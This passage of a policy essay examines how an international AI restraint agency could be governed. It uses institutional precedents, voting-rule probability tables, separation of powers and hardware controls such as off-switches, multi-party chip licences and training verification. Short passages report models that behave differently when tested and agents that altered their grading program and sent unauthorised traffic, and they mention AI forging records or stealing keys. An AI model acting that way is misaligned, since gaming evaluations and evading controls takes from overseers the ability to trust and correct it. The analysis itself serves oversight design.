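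Bolton also said that Iraq was irrelevant to Bustani's job. Bolton's former deputy, Avis Bohlen, disagreed because recruiting new members was part of the job, according to the Sun Journal. In a 2002 document, Bolton's own office had complained that Bustani was seeking an inappropriate role in Iraq, so Iraq was clearly part of the dispute. Bohlen also said that others besides Bolton believed Bustani had overstepped his role on Iraq and other matters. The evidence doesn't show how much of the campaign was about Iraq and how much was about Bustani's management.

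Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that its Director-General wasn't an ordinary member of staff and that his dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's reach. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*. It found the reasons for the dismissal extremely vague and said that he had received no procedural guarantees. It also reasoned that if member states could dismiss the head of an organisation at will, its officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change.

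Grant and Keohane's distinction between officials who are agents and those who are trustees helps explain this disagreement. Agents should carry out their principals' wishes, while trustees, such as judges, should do the duties of their office even when those who appointed them object. Washington treated Bustani as an agent who had stopped following instructions, but the tribunal treated him more like a trustee. An AI agency would need to decide in advance which role its Director-General had. A council that wanted honest findings about American and Chinese data centres would need a trustee.

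In July 2003, almost 15 months after the vote, the tribunal set aside Bustani's dismissal. It awarded him the pay he would have received until May 2005, plus €50,000 for the injury to him and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for the injury, which he planned to give to the agency's programme for developing countries. He did not seek to return. The OPCW had to pay the award, though the United States, its largest funder, had led the campaign against him. If the money came from the ordinary budget, the United States covered only about a fifth of it.

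The ruling protects independent officials, but it would make incompetent ones harder to remove. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal if an independent and impartial body heard the official's defence. A Director-General who was merely slow and disorganised could presumably stay until their term ended, which might be a serious problem in an AI emergency. The rules could list incompetence as a ground for dismissal and require an outside panel to hear the case within, say, a month.

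Bob Rigg, who resigned from the OPCW in protest at the vote, identified two weaknesses in the agency's design. Its head audited governments but had none of the legal protection that a national auditor-general has, and the agency had no significant financial reserves. A reserve equal to one year's spending would have covered the loss of the American contribution for about four and a half years. In an AI agency for which the United States and China each paid half the budget, the same reserve would last two years if one of them stopped paying.

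### What the chemical weapons agency achieved

The OPCW survived the dispute and did much of what its founders wanted. By July 2023, when the last declared American weapon was destroyed, it had verified the destruction of all the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles, a total of 72,304 tonnes (OPCW 2023). It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013, and its membership has grown to 193 states.

Undeclared weapons have been a harder problem. When Syria joined in 2013, Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 locations, but the agency has reason to believe there were about 100 more. Syria's air force later used sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the other members took away Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The punishment doesn't seem to have changed Assad's behaviour.

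Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in 2024, and Syria's new government opened its records and sites to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspectors found dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets, and OPCW members restored Syria's vote in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August the OPCW confirmed that 42 bombs had been destroyed, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction it had verified since 2014, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

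The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did well at verifying the destruction of weapons that governments were willing to give up, and it kept the Syrian case open until a more cooperative government came to power. A twelve-year wait would be much less useful for AI. Inspectors can still destroy a hidden chemical bomb when they find it years later, but a developer could copy a hidden AI model to other computers within hours.

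### The terrorist sanctions list

The UN Security Council has powers over individuals as well as governments. From 1999 it required every member state to freeze the assets of people and groups on a list that came to cover the Taliban, Osama bin Laden and al-Qaida. This stopped suspects from moving their money to a country with weaker laws, although it is hard to measure how many attacks it prevented. A committee of the Council's 15 members chose the names in private, often using intelligence it couldn't share. People on the list had no hearing and at first could not apply for removal themselves.

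Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. After the UN Security Council's sanctions committee put him on its sanctions list in 2001, the Swiss authorities stopped him from crossing their territory, so he could barely leave town. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation in 2005 for lack of evidence, but he stayed on the list until 2009.

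Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the same list, challenged the European Union's decision to freeze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had violated his rights to defend himself and to effective judicial review, even though it was carrying out a Security Council decision. The court could cancel the European law that put the UN listing into effect, though not the listing itself. This threatened the whole system, because European governments might no longer be able to enforce the list.

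The Council responded in 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews people's requests to be taken off the list. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Council. Before that, a single government could keep someone on the list by objecting. The committee removed Kadi in 2012, 11 years after listing him. The European court dismissed the final appeals in his case in 2013.

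In roughly its first decade, the office completed about 90 cases, and around seven in ten ended with removal from the list, so the review was more than a formality. The removal rate doesn't show how many names were listed by mistake, since people with strong cases are more likely to apply, and some applicants may have cut earlier ties to terrorism. The office depended on the Council's goodwill, covered only this one list and could not force governments to share intelligence. Daniel Kipfer, who held the post from 2018, resigned in 2021 over the office's lack of institutional independence.

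A restraint regime might well create similar lists of researchers with dangerous skills or companies barred from buying chips. It could copy the 2011 rule by giving each person on the list an early review, after which the restriction would lapse unless the regime's own council agreed to keep it. But the Security Council agreed to reform its list only after a court in Luxembourg, outside its control, had made enforcement difficult. That court would have much less influence over the United States and China if they ran an AI list together.

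### Oil-for-Food

The UN also ran a programme that let Iraq sell oil under sanctions, provided it spent the money on food, medicine and other approved purposes. Between 1996 and 2003 the programme handled about $64 billion in oil sales. It reduced hunger and helped keep the sanctions in place while Iraq remained without weapons of mass destruction. It also gave Saddam Hussein's government considerable choice over its customers and suppliers, and the government used that choice to extract bribes from them.

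In January 2004, after Saddam Hussein's fall, the Iraqi newspaper al-Mada published a list of people and companies that had allegedly received rights to buy oil cheaply under the UN's Oil-for-Food programme. The UN appointed an independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank. It concluded in 2005 that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion through illegal surcharges and kickbacks, and that more than 2,000 companies had made improper payments. Iraq made far more from smuggling oil outside the programme. Members of the Security Council knew about much of the smuggling but tolerated it, partly because it benefited Jordan and Turkey, which were American allies.

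Volcker's inquiry also accused the programme's director, Benon Sevan, of taking nearly $150,000 from an oil trader's business. He denied it and returned to Cyprus. American prosecutors later charged him but never brought him to trial. The inquiry found that Alexander Yakovlev, a UN purchasing officer, had asked for a bribe and taken money from other UN suppliers. The Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, lifted his immunity, and Yakovlev pleaded guilty in New York.

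The UN then strengthened its protection for whistleblowers and set up an ethics office. Some governments pursued companies at home, and an Australian inquiry found that the country's former wheat export monopoly had paid more than $200 million to Saddam's government. These consequences came after the programme had ended. The Security Council members who had ignored the smuggling while supervising the programme faced no comparable penalty.

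### Immunity and cholera in Haiti

Yakovlev's case shows how immunity is supposed to work. Under a 1946 convention, national courts can't hear a case against the UN unless the UN agrees, and most of its staff are immune for their official acts. Without this protection, a government could control international officials by suing or arresting them. In the 1990s, for example, companies in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on the independence of judges, for millions of dollars after he criticised the country's courts in an interview. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that he was immune. An AI inspector who reported an illegal data centre would need similar protection.

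But the same rule protects an organisation from people it has harmed. In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti near a base of UN peacekeepers from Nepal. Sewage from the base had almost certainly contaminated a river that people drank from and washed in. The disease killed nearly 10,000 people and made about 800,000 ill. Journalists found the leaking sewage within weeks, and a French epidemiologist traced the outbreak to the base, but the UN refused for years to accept responsibility.

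The 1946 convention on UN immunity requires the UN to provide another way of settling private claims if courts can't hear them. The UN's agreement with Haiti also provided for a claims commission, but nobody ever set one up. When 5,000 cholera victims asked for compensation in 2011, the UN took over a year to reply that their claims were "not receivable". American courts then dismissed a lawsuit because the UN was immune. In 2016 Philip Alston, a UN human rights expert, called the UN's position morally unconscionable and legally indefensible. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians that December and proposed a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help victims, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

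Peacekeepers have often done better than they did in Haiti. Studies of civil wars generally find that fighting is less likely to restart where the UN has sent peacekeepers. The UN also improved its waste treatment after Haiti's cholera outbreak, though this helped future Haitians more than those who had already lost relatives.

The UN's own employees have better remedies than people whose children died of cholera, who have no independent judge to hear their claims. The independent tribunal that compensated Bustani still hears cases from staff. In February 2026 it ordered the World Trade Organization to compensate two former deputy heads whose contracts its Director-General had ended (Kanth 2026, in *Trade*).

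In 2019 the US Supreme Court allowed Indian fishermen and farmers to seek damages from the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, over a power plant it had financed. The court held that such bodies have no more immunity than foreign governments do, unless a treaty gives them more. The fishermen and farmers still lost, because lower courts decided that their claim had too little to do with business in the United States.

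An AI agency could harm outsiders too. If it disabled a cluster of chips by mistake, a hospital might lose its scanning software or a company might go bankrupt. The founding treaty could keep inspectors immune from national courts but let victims take claims to an independent tribunal, with money set aside beforehand. If the agency's members set up the tribunal later, they would already know who was claiming and how much the claims would cost them.

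### Interpol's notices

Interpol helps police forces share information and has no power to arrest anyone. Its best-known tool is the Red Notice, which asks police around the world to find a person whom a member country wants to extradite. Much of Interpol's work is valuable and uncontroversial. Its database of child abuse images, for instance, has helped investigators identify tens of thousands of victims.

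Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political cases, but governments sometimes use its notices to pursue critics abroad. Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain, was living in Australia as a refugee. In November 2018 police in Thailand detained him on his honeymoon because of a Red Notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol's policy prohibited it from issuing a notice against a refugee at the request of the country he had fled, and Interpol soon cancelled this one. But by then Bahrain was seeking his extradition directly, and Thailand held him for more than two months until an international campaign won his release.

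Interpol checks requests for Red Notices before publishing them, and an independent commission reviews complaints about its files. The commission's decisions have been binding since 2017. Its annual reports suggest it has found a breach of the rules in roughly half of the complaints it decides. We can't infer from that share how many of the more than 10,000 Red Notices issued each year are abusive, because most of their targets never complain. The commission has given individuals a real remedy, although it is slow and largely confidential.

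Interpol has also been unable to protect its own leaders. In September 2018 its president, Meng Hongwei, who was also China's vice-minister of public security, disappeared on a visit home. China later announced that it had detained him, and a court sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison for bribery. He may have been guilty, but China was able to detain Interpol's president without first explaining why. A Chinese inspector at an AI agency would therefore have good reason to fear the consequences of reporting on a Chinese laboratory.

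### How would an AI agency differ?

In all these cases, governments had far more influence over officials than ordinary people did, and reform usually followed public exposure. Sources the organisations didn't control, such as an Iraqi newspaper and a French epidemiologist, exposed the worst abuses. These examples can't show how often international bodies fail, because the public never hears about successful cover-ups and rarely hears about routine successes. But they suggest that secrecy would be especially dangerous in an AI agency, because journalists would find its technical files much harder to interpret than physical evidence such as sewage pipes.

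Exposure can also make an institution too cautious. Grant and Keohane point out that the World Bank, after fierce criticism of its dams, would probably be reluctant to build more even where they would help. After a scandal over one exemption, an AI agency might likewise refuse safe ones for years.

Some of an AI agency's work would resemble the IAEA's. Inspectors could count chips at a declared site without being as intelligent as the models running on them. Judging what a model can do is harder. Rost points out that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that none exists, and that some models already detect tests and behave differently during them. The nuclear precedent is therefore more encouraging for enforcing limits on hardware than for deciding which large training runs are safe. An official could also hide a favour more easily in a disputed test result than in a chip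 count.

An agency that could order companies to stop training or disable their chips would also have more direct power than the IAEA or the OPCW. It could do more to stop a violation, but it could also harm people immediately, without waiting for a government to act on its findings. The corrections in these cases would have been too slow for an agency that can act this quickly. Nada waited almost eight years to be removed from the sanctions list, and Haitians waited six for an apology. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, if the agency wrongly shut a company down for two years, its rivals could by then need only an eighth as much computation to get the same results.

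## How should the power to stop AI development be divided?

Wrongly shutting down a laboratory could do serious damage within days, but so could a dangerous training run that an agency needed months of votes to stop. Requiring more governments to agree to a shutdown makes a wrongful one harder to order, but it also makes it easier for a single corrupt government to protect a project that everyone else wants to stop.

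### Two members, two vetoes

The MIRI draft relies heavily on vetoes. The Executive Council needs consensus to act on its own initiative, so either of its initial members, the United States and China, can block such action. Each can also veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body. Scher and colleagues wanted a technical agency that could move quickly while governments kept the power to overrule it.

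The effect of a veto depends on what happens if nobody acts. If an American company asks for an exemption from the training limits and China vetoes it, the ban stays in force. But if the Director-General lowers the limits because algorithms have improved, a government that wants looser rules can make her emergency change lapse by withholding its approval for thirty days. Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. It does protect the written limits, but it can also stop anyone from tightening them when they go out of date.

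Requiring consensus could also protect a bad Director-General during her four-year term, which the Council can renew once. The draft has no separate voting rule for recalling her, so presumably both governments would have to agree. If she had been passing American secrets to China, China could block her removal. The United States could veto her decisions one by one, which would limit the harm she could do but also paralyse the agency.

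The weakest part of the arrangement is the rule for challenge inspections. Any party can request one if it has credible information about a suspicious site. Once the Council approves, the host government must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. But approval needs consensus, and the draft doesn't require a Council member to stand aside when the site is its own. If China asked to inspect a data centre in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection by withholding its approval.

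China might still learn a lot about the data centre. Under the draft, both governments do their own verification through their intelligence services, and the agency must tell both governments everything it knows. The draft also lets any party with credible evidence of a superintelligence project take "protective actions", including military strikes as a last resort. The Council reviews these actions afterwards, but a finding that a strike was unjustified seems to need consensus too, so the attacker could block it. The veto therefore obstructs a fairly mild step like an inspection but does little to prevent an airstrike.

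An earlier version spread the power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a council of fifteen states, each with one vote and no veto. Five would be the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a conference of all the parties would elect the other ten. The council could approve a challenge inspection by majority vote, but would need two-thirds to appoint or recall the Director-General or to allow an exemption. The conference would set overall policy and adopt the budget.

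With all fifteen voting, the United States would need at least seven others to join it to stop an inspection in Nevada. Scher and colleagues argue that their smaller council reflects geopolitical realities and could change the rules faster. They may be right that neither great power would accept the larger one.

### What nine votes can do

A simple example shows what different voting rules protect against. Imagine a council of nine states, each with a 20 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others. Captured members always vote for the wrong side, and honest members always vote for the right one. The probability that exactly *k* of the nine are captured is

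P(*k*) = C(9, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(9 − *k*)

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. Under majority rule, five captured members can push through a wrongful measure or vote down a necessary one. Adding the probabilities for five, six, seven, eight and nine gives about 2 per cent.

If every member has a veto, a wrongful measure passes only if all nine are captured. The chance of that is 0.2^9, or about 5 in 10 million. But a single captured member can block a necessary measure, and the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.8^9, or about 87 per cent.

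| Votes needed to act | Chance that captured members can force a wrongful measure | Chance that they can block a necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.00005% | 87% |

For a council of two that decides by consensus, as in the MIRI draft, the figures are 4 per cent and 36 per cent.

The best row depends on the decision. An unnecessary inspection wastes a few days and may expose some trade secrets, but missing a hidden training run could be disastrous, so it makes sense to let a minority order inspections. Destroying a data centre is much harder to undo and should require far more votes. The MIRI draft does almost the opposite, requiring consensus for an inspection but letting one government decide to use force.

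These figures hold only if the members are independent. If whatever captures one of the nine captures all of them, the chance of a wrongful measure is 20 per cent under every rule in the table. This could happen if all nine governments relied on the same company's AI for their intelligence analysis, or if all nine feared the same superpower. Even a one in twenty chance that something captures the whole council at once raises the risk of a wrongful unanimous vote to at least 5 per cent, about 100,000 times the risk with independent members.

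A council would therefore gain more from a few members with their own experts and intelligence services than from many who depend on the same patron. (The example also leaves out honest disagreement, which would make blocking more common under every rule that needs more than a simple majority.)

### Older answers to the veto

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for controlling them to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States promised to give up its own bombs once the system was working.

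The Soviet government wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it refused to give up the veto. It understandably objected to majority voting, because the United States and its friends had a comfortable majority at the UN, and a vote to punish the Soviet Union could in effect have been an American decision. In terms of the nine-member example, the other votes weren't independent. The Commission endorsed the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

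The Chemical Weapons Convention removes the veto over inspections rather than punishments, and its members have accepted this. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within twelve hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision.

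On a council of nine, seven members would have to object, so captured members could block an inspection only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But a hostile government could demand inspections just to harass a rival or learn its secrets. The convention lets the inspected country protect sensitive material unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment and papers. The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in any one country.

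Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, but theirs can't begin until the Council agrees, whereas the treaty's go ahead unless its council objects. Restoring the treaty's rule would be easy to draft. But with only the United States and China on the Council, every request would then succeed until the yearly limit ran out, because if either accused the other, both would have to stand aside and nobody would be left to object. That might suit two governments that distrust each other.

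No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had used its right to request a challenge inspection by 2025, nearly three decades after the treaty took effect. The threat of inspection may have been enough to deter violations, or governments may have feared the embarrassment of accusing another member and finding nothing. A good rule for voting on inspections doesn't help if no government is willing to request one.

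A third precedent, weighted voting, is meant to attract a powerful state without giving it complete control. Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 under American leadership, ran the first global commercial communications satellite system. Members' votes were weighted by their financial stakes, which depended on how much they used the system. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has discussed Intelsat as a model for governing that technology.

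The United States began with more than 60 per cent of the votes in Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, but the permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped any member's share at 40 per cent. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three governors, whatever their shares. The second route prevented the largest member from blocking a decision alone.

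Weighted votes make the largest member a much more valuable target for capture. Suppose one of the nine states had 40 per cent of the votes and the other eight had 7.5 per cent each. If each state still had a 20 per cent chance of being captured, the risk of a wrongful majority decision would rise from 2 per cent to about 10 per cent, because the largest member and any two others would form a majority. Requiring two-thirds of the votes would cut the risk to about 1 per cent, but the largest member could then block any decision on its own unless the rules also copied Intelsat's second route.

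### Off-switches against the central body

All these voting rules work only if the agency obeys its council. An agency that controlled most of the world's advanced chips might disobey, but a multi-sovereign regime would give member states the means to stop it.

In this design, a central body gathers most of the world's frontier computing power into a few sites, supervises AI development there and cuts off states that break the rules. Member states keep remote off-switches for those sites, and a large minority of states, perhaps 30 per cent, can shut a site down even if the central body objects. If the switches fail, states with the necessary weapons can bomb the sites, which are located far from cities for this reason.

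The threshold is low so that a dangerous project's allies can't protect it by refusing to vote. But on a council of nine, 30 per cent means three members, and the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 26 per cent, as the table shows. With 100 members, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of capture, the risk of a wrongful shutdown would be only about 1 per cent, because it would take 30 votes and on average only 20 members would be captured. However, many of those 100 states would depend on the same few great powers. A government with thirty loyal client states could switch off the AI systems that other countries' hospitals and banks relied on, and might be able to extort concessions just by threatening to.

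Relying on bombing as the last safeguard would help some states much more than others. The United States, Russia and China could destroy a distant data centre, while Kenya could not. The safeguard might work against a captured agency, but it would leave the final decision with the governments that are already hardest to restrain. The central body would also have more to misuse than MIRI's agency, because it would be developing advanced AI itself.

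Letting a minority stop AI development is less dangerous if the stop is short. Suppose three of nine members could pause a training run for 72 hours, but extending the pause required five. Captured members could still cause a wrongful pause 26 per cent of the time, but they could extend it only 2 per cent of the time. The rules would have to prevent the same three members from ordering a new pause every 72 hours.

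### Separating the jobs

A body that controls every stage of a case can abuse its power under any voting rule. Suppose inspectors report that a company in Brazil has trained an illegal model, and the company says it was running a weather forecast. If the same body wrote the limit, carried out the search, decided who was right and seized the chips, it would have a strong reason to defend any mistake it had made.

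A safer arrangement would give these jobs to different people. A council would write general rules before it knew whose case would come up. Inspectors would establish what happened in Brazil, and a separate enforcement office would decide whether to order a shutdown. The company could then appeal to a tribunal whose judges did not depend on the other bodies for their positions.

The MIRI draft separates these jobs only slightly. The agency's staff do the monitoring, but the Executive Council makes the policy, decides whether a state has broken the agreement, and can require that state to give up AI hardware. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. But the draft provides no court, so Brazil could lose its chips on the decision of two governments whose companies compete with its own.

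Separate bodies take longer to act, which could be fatal in an emergency. One solution is to let the enforcement office take reversible steps before the tribunal rules. It could cut power to the Brazilian site immediately, and the tribunal could rule within, say, ten days. Nobody could destroy the chips or publish the company's secrets before the ruling.

The separation would be a formality if the same two governments filled all the posts. Different groups of states could appoint the judges and the head of enforcement, with terms ending in different years so that nobody could replace all of them at once. Each office would also need money that the others couldn't withhold.

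### A named person and a tested stop

Even in a well-designed set of offices, everyone may wait for someone else to act. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) that organisations lose control of AI by delegating one decision after another until nobody is in a position to refuse. The paper is mainly about AI companies, but most of its advice would also apply to an international agency.

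One definition of control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time to change the outcome. They must also be held accountable if they fail to do so. By this definition, an auditor who can only publish a report has no control, and neither does a council that learns about a training run after the company has released the model.

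Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for public answers with a named decision-maker, a date when the arrangement began, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has tested it, the organisation should say so. For a restraint agency, a good answer might be that a particular duty officer has been able to cut power to every declared site since March and took eleven minutes to do it in the last drill, whereas "the Council would intervene" would not be an adequate answer.

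They also want each important decision recorded before anyone acts on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence, and the summary would leave out objectors' names so that junior staff could speak up safely. Reviewers would ask whether a decision was reasonable given what the official knew, not only whether it turned out well, because officials judged on outcomes alone would protect themselves by refusing everything.

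Rosenbacke and colleagues would put supervisors inside each AI laboratory and give them the power to halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors' salaries, and no laboratory could dismiss a supervisor. They judge a supervisor's independence by who can fire him and who pays his pension. By that test, each inspector in the MIRI draft is independent only of the other country, which is a good reason for the draft to require inspectors from both.

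A supervisor with strong powers may still fail to use them. The Swiss financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller measures, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Supervisors may also misread what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers at OpenAI saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, about two months before an audit showed how serious it was. A duty officer who could shut down a site in eleven minutes would have made little difference during those months, because nobody would have known to call her.

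The paper supports its proposals with fifty older mechanisms, from football refereeing to bank supervision. These show that the ideas are practical, but not how often they prevent disasters, and the paper acknowledges that the theories behind its measures don't establish that the measures will work. If an international agency published the duty officer's name, spies and criminals would know whom to threaten or bribe. The agency could instead give the name to the Council and the supervisor at once, and publish it after her shift or term had ended.

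### Chips that need several signatures

Hardware could make it harder for one government to ignore the others. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that wouldn't begin a very large training run until they had verified a cryptographic signature from every required party. Each party would sign with its own secret digital key. This would work much like the rule that two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile.

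Another version uses licences that expire. The chip slows down or stops unless a circuit on it regularly receives signed permission to continue. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install off-switches in each other's data centres, or make chips that need continuing approval from several governments, though they don't require either. Under either arrangement, a country that left the agreement would lose the use of its chips.

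Even with these devices, the designers would have to decide who should have the power by choosing a voting rule. If all nine members had to sign before chips could keep running, any one of them could halt the world's AI by not signing. Requiring all nine signatures to shut chips down would instead let any one member protect an illegal project. Voting with cryptographic keys rather than a show of hands would make the result harder to disobey, but the probabilities in the table would stay the same.

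Hardware that requires approval from several parties is not ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms and put this one in the lowest category, "speculative". There was no prototype, and nobody had worked out how to manage the keys or what should happen when one signatory doesn't reply.

Off-switches are more developed, but they exist only as designs. In the most detailed design, thousands of small circuits across the chip each count down an allowance and stop working unless a new licence arrives. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would need between 18 months and four years of development, then four more years to become widespread. On that estimate, if chip companies started at the end of 2026, most AI chips would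 have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that the main obstacle to hardware controls is persuading companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to adopt them, not technical feasibility. That may be true of expiring licences, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But it can't fully explain why nobody has built multi-party approval, even as a demonstration.

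Some controls would give the central authority much more power than others. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that run only code an international authority has approved, such as the code for using one model on one type of server. This would make forbidden training very difficult, but whoever approved the code would decide what all the world's AI chips could do. Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips would be less intrusive. Training a large model usually involves thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, while using an existing model needs at most a few hundred. Scher and Thiergart thought such limits could be ready within a year. Ansari is more doubtful about building them into the chips, and warns that developers are learning to train over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained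 models with up to ten billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) over ordinary internet links between continents.

For now, the most dependable off-switch is the electricity supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include kill-switches. According to the paper, if other measures fail, the operator of a monitored site can cut the power to every chip from a single point. This requires no new technology, but someone loyal to the regime must have access to the switch.

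It also requires knowing where the site is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, had located the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it was looking only for large facilities. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the forbidden training range, which implies that a hidden site with 1,000 could reach it in about twelve days. No arrangement of votes or keys would stop such a site if its chips had no working locks and nobody knew it existed.

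### Checking without learning secrets

Inspectors would also have to check what known sites were doing without revealing one country's methods to another. One approach uses hashes, short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the file changes its hash, but nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash alone.

During training, software on the chips would save regular snapshots of the model and send their fingerprints to the inspectors. The inspectors would later choose some stretches of training at random. For each stretch, the company would load the starting snapshot and the data onto a neutral computer cluster that both sides trusted, and the cluster would repeat that part of the training. If the result matched the next fingerprint, the company had told the truth about that stretch. The inspectors would learn whether it matched without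 seeing the model.

They wouldn't have to repeat all the training. If a company had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, checking fifty at random would expose it about 92 per cent of the time. But the check covers only the training the company declared, so it can't detect another run on hidden chips. Ansari thinks these methods still need research. The neutral cluster is necessary because purely mathematical proofs that reveal only whether a claim is true are currently too slow for such large calculations. Both governments would have to trust whoever built and guarded it.

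Secure areas on chips can also prove what a computer is running without revealing the code. Nvidia's H100 already has one, but according to Ansari the current version can't cover a job spread over many chips, which rules out all large training runs. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into Intel's older version of the technology.

Ansari argues that a treaty should rely on equipment that shows when somebody has interfered with it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors put on containers. This is more realistic than relying on equipment that nobody can break, because a government with physical possession of a chip and a good laboratory will probably find a way to break it. But for AI the warning has to arrive quickly. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach the forbidden range in a little over a day, on the same assumptions as before. An inspector who came once a month and found a broken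 seal would be weeks too late, since the owner could already have copied the model elsewhere. The seals would have to send an alarm as soon as anyone touched them, and the duty officer would have to treat a loss of contact as an alarm too.

| Tool | State in 2026 | Who could subvert it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Ready to use | A host that delays entry, or a bribed inspector |
| Monitoring of power use | Ready for rough checks | An operator who disguises training as other heavy computing |
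| Checks on a chip's location | Software versions are close | A government that builds equipment to fake the signals |
| Fingerprints and repeated training | Needs research | A company with undeclared chips, or whoever runs the neutral cluster |
| Off-switches and expiring licences | Designs only | The chipmaker, or anyone who steals the keys |
| Training approval by several parties | No prototype | Key-holders who collude, or one who refuses to sign |

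The chipmaker is in an especially strong position because it could secretly build a way round the licence circuit into every chip it sold, and its home government might be the first to hear of it. Some designers therefore want the security circuits to use published designs that any country's engineers can examine. The engineers would still have to cut open a random sample of finished chips to check that the factory had followed the design.

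The AI systems might also interfere. During the incident that ended in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents altered the program grading them. A more capable model might try to forge a training record or steal a signing key. The keys and alarms should therefore be kept on separate, simple computers that no AI agent can reach, and a person should be able to cut the power by hand.

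## What can hold the most powerful governments to the rules?

If the United States or China wanted to keep a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia running, its soldiers could stop anyone sent to cut the power. Other members could respond with sanctions or threats, but these would deter Kenya far more than these two powers, which have the two largest economies, nuclear weapons and the leading AI companies. The regime would also rely on the two governments to enforce its rules against everyone else, because the members best able to do so would be the ones with the least to fear from punishment.

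### Why rulers' promises are hard to believe

Kings had a similar problem when they wanted to borrow money. A lender could sue a merchant who didn't pay, but not a king who controlled the courts. In 1604–5, the English Crown forced its subjects to lend it £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 in December 1609. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, ask how such a ruler can make a credible commitment, a promise that others have good reason to believe.

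A king can make his promises credible in two ways. He can build a record of keeping his word, or he can accept rules that leave him no room to break it. A good record helps because a king who cheats his lenders will struggle to borrow again. But this only works while he cares about the future, and kings whose survival was at stake in a war often cheated their lenders.

The model of dismissal shows why. Suppose staying in an AI treaty is worth 1 a year to a government, which values next year at 0.9 times this year. The future benefits of staying are worth 9, so it wouldn't cheat for a one-off gain of 2. If it came to think it had only a 50 per cent chance of surviving each year, those benefits would be worth about 0.8, and it would cheat. A government might think this way if it was losing a war or believed its rival was about to build superintelligence, and those are the times when everyone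 else would most need it to keep its promise.

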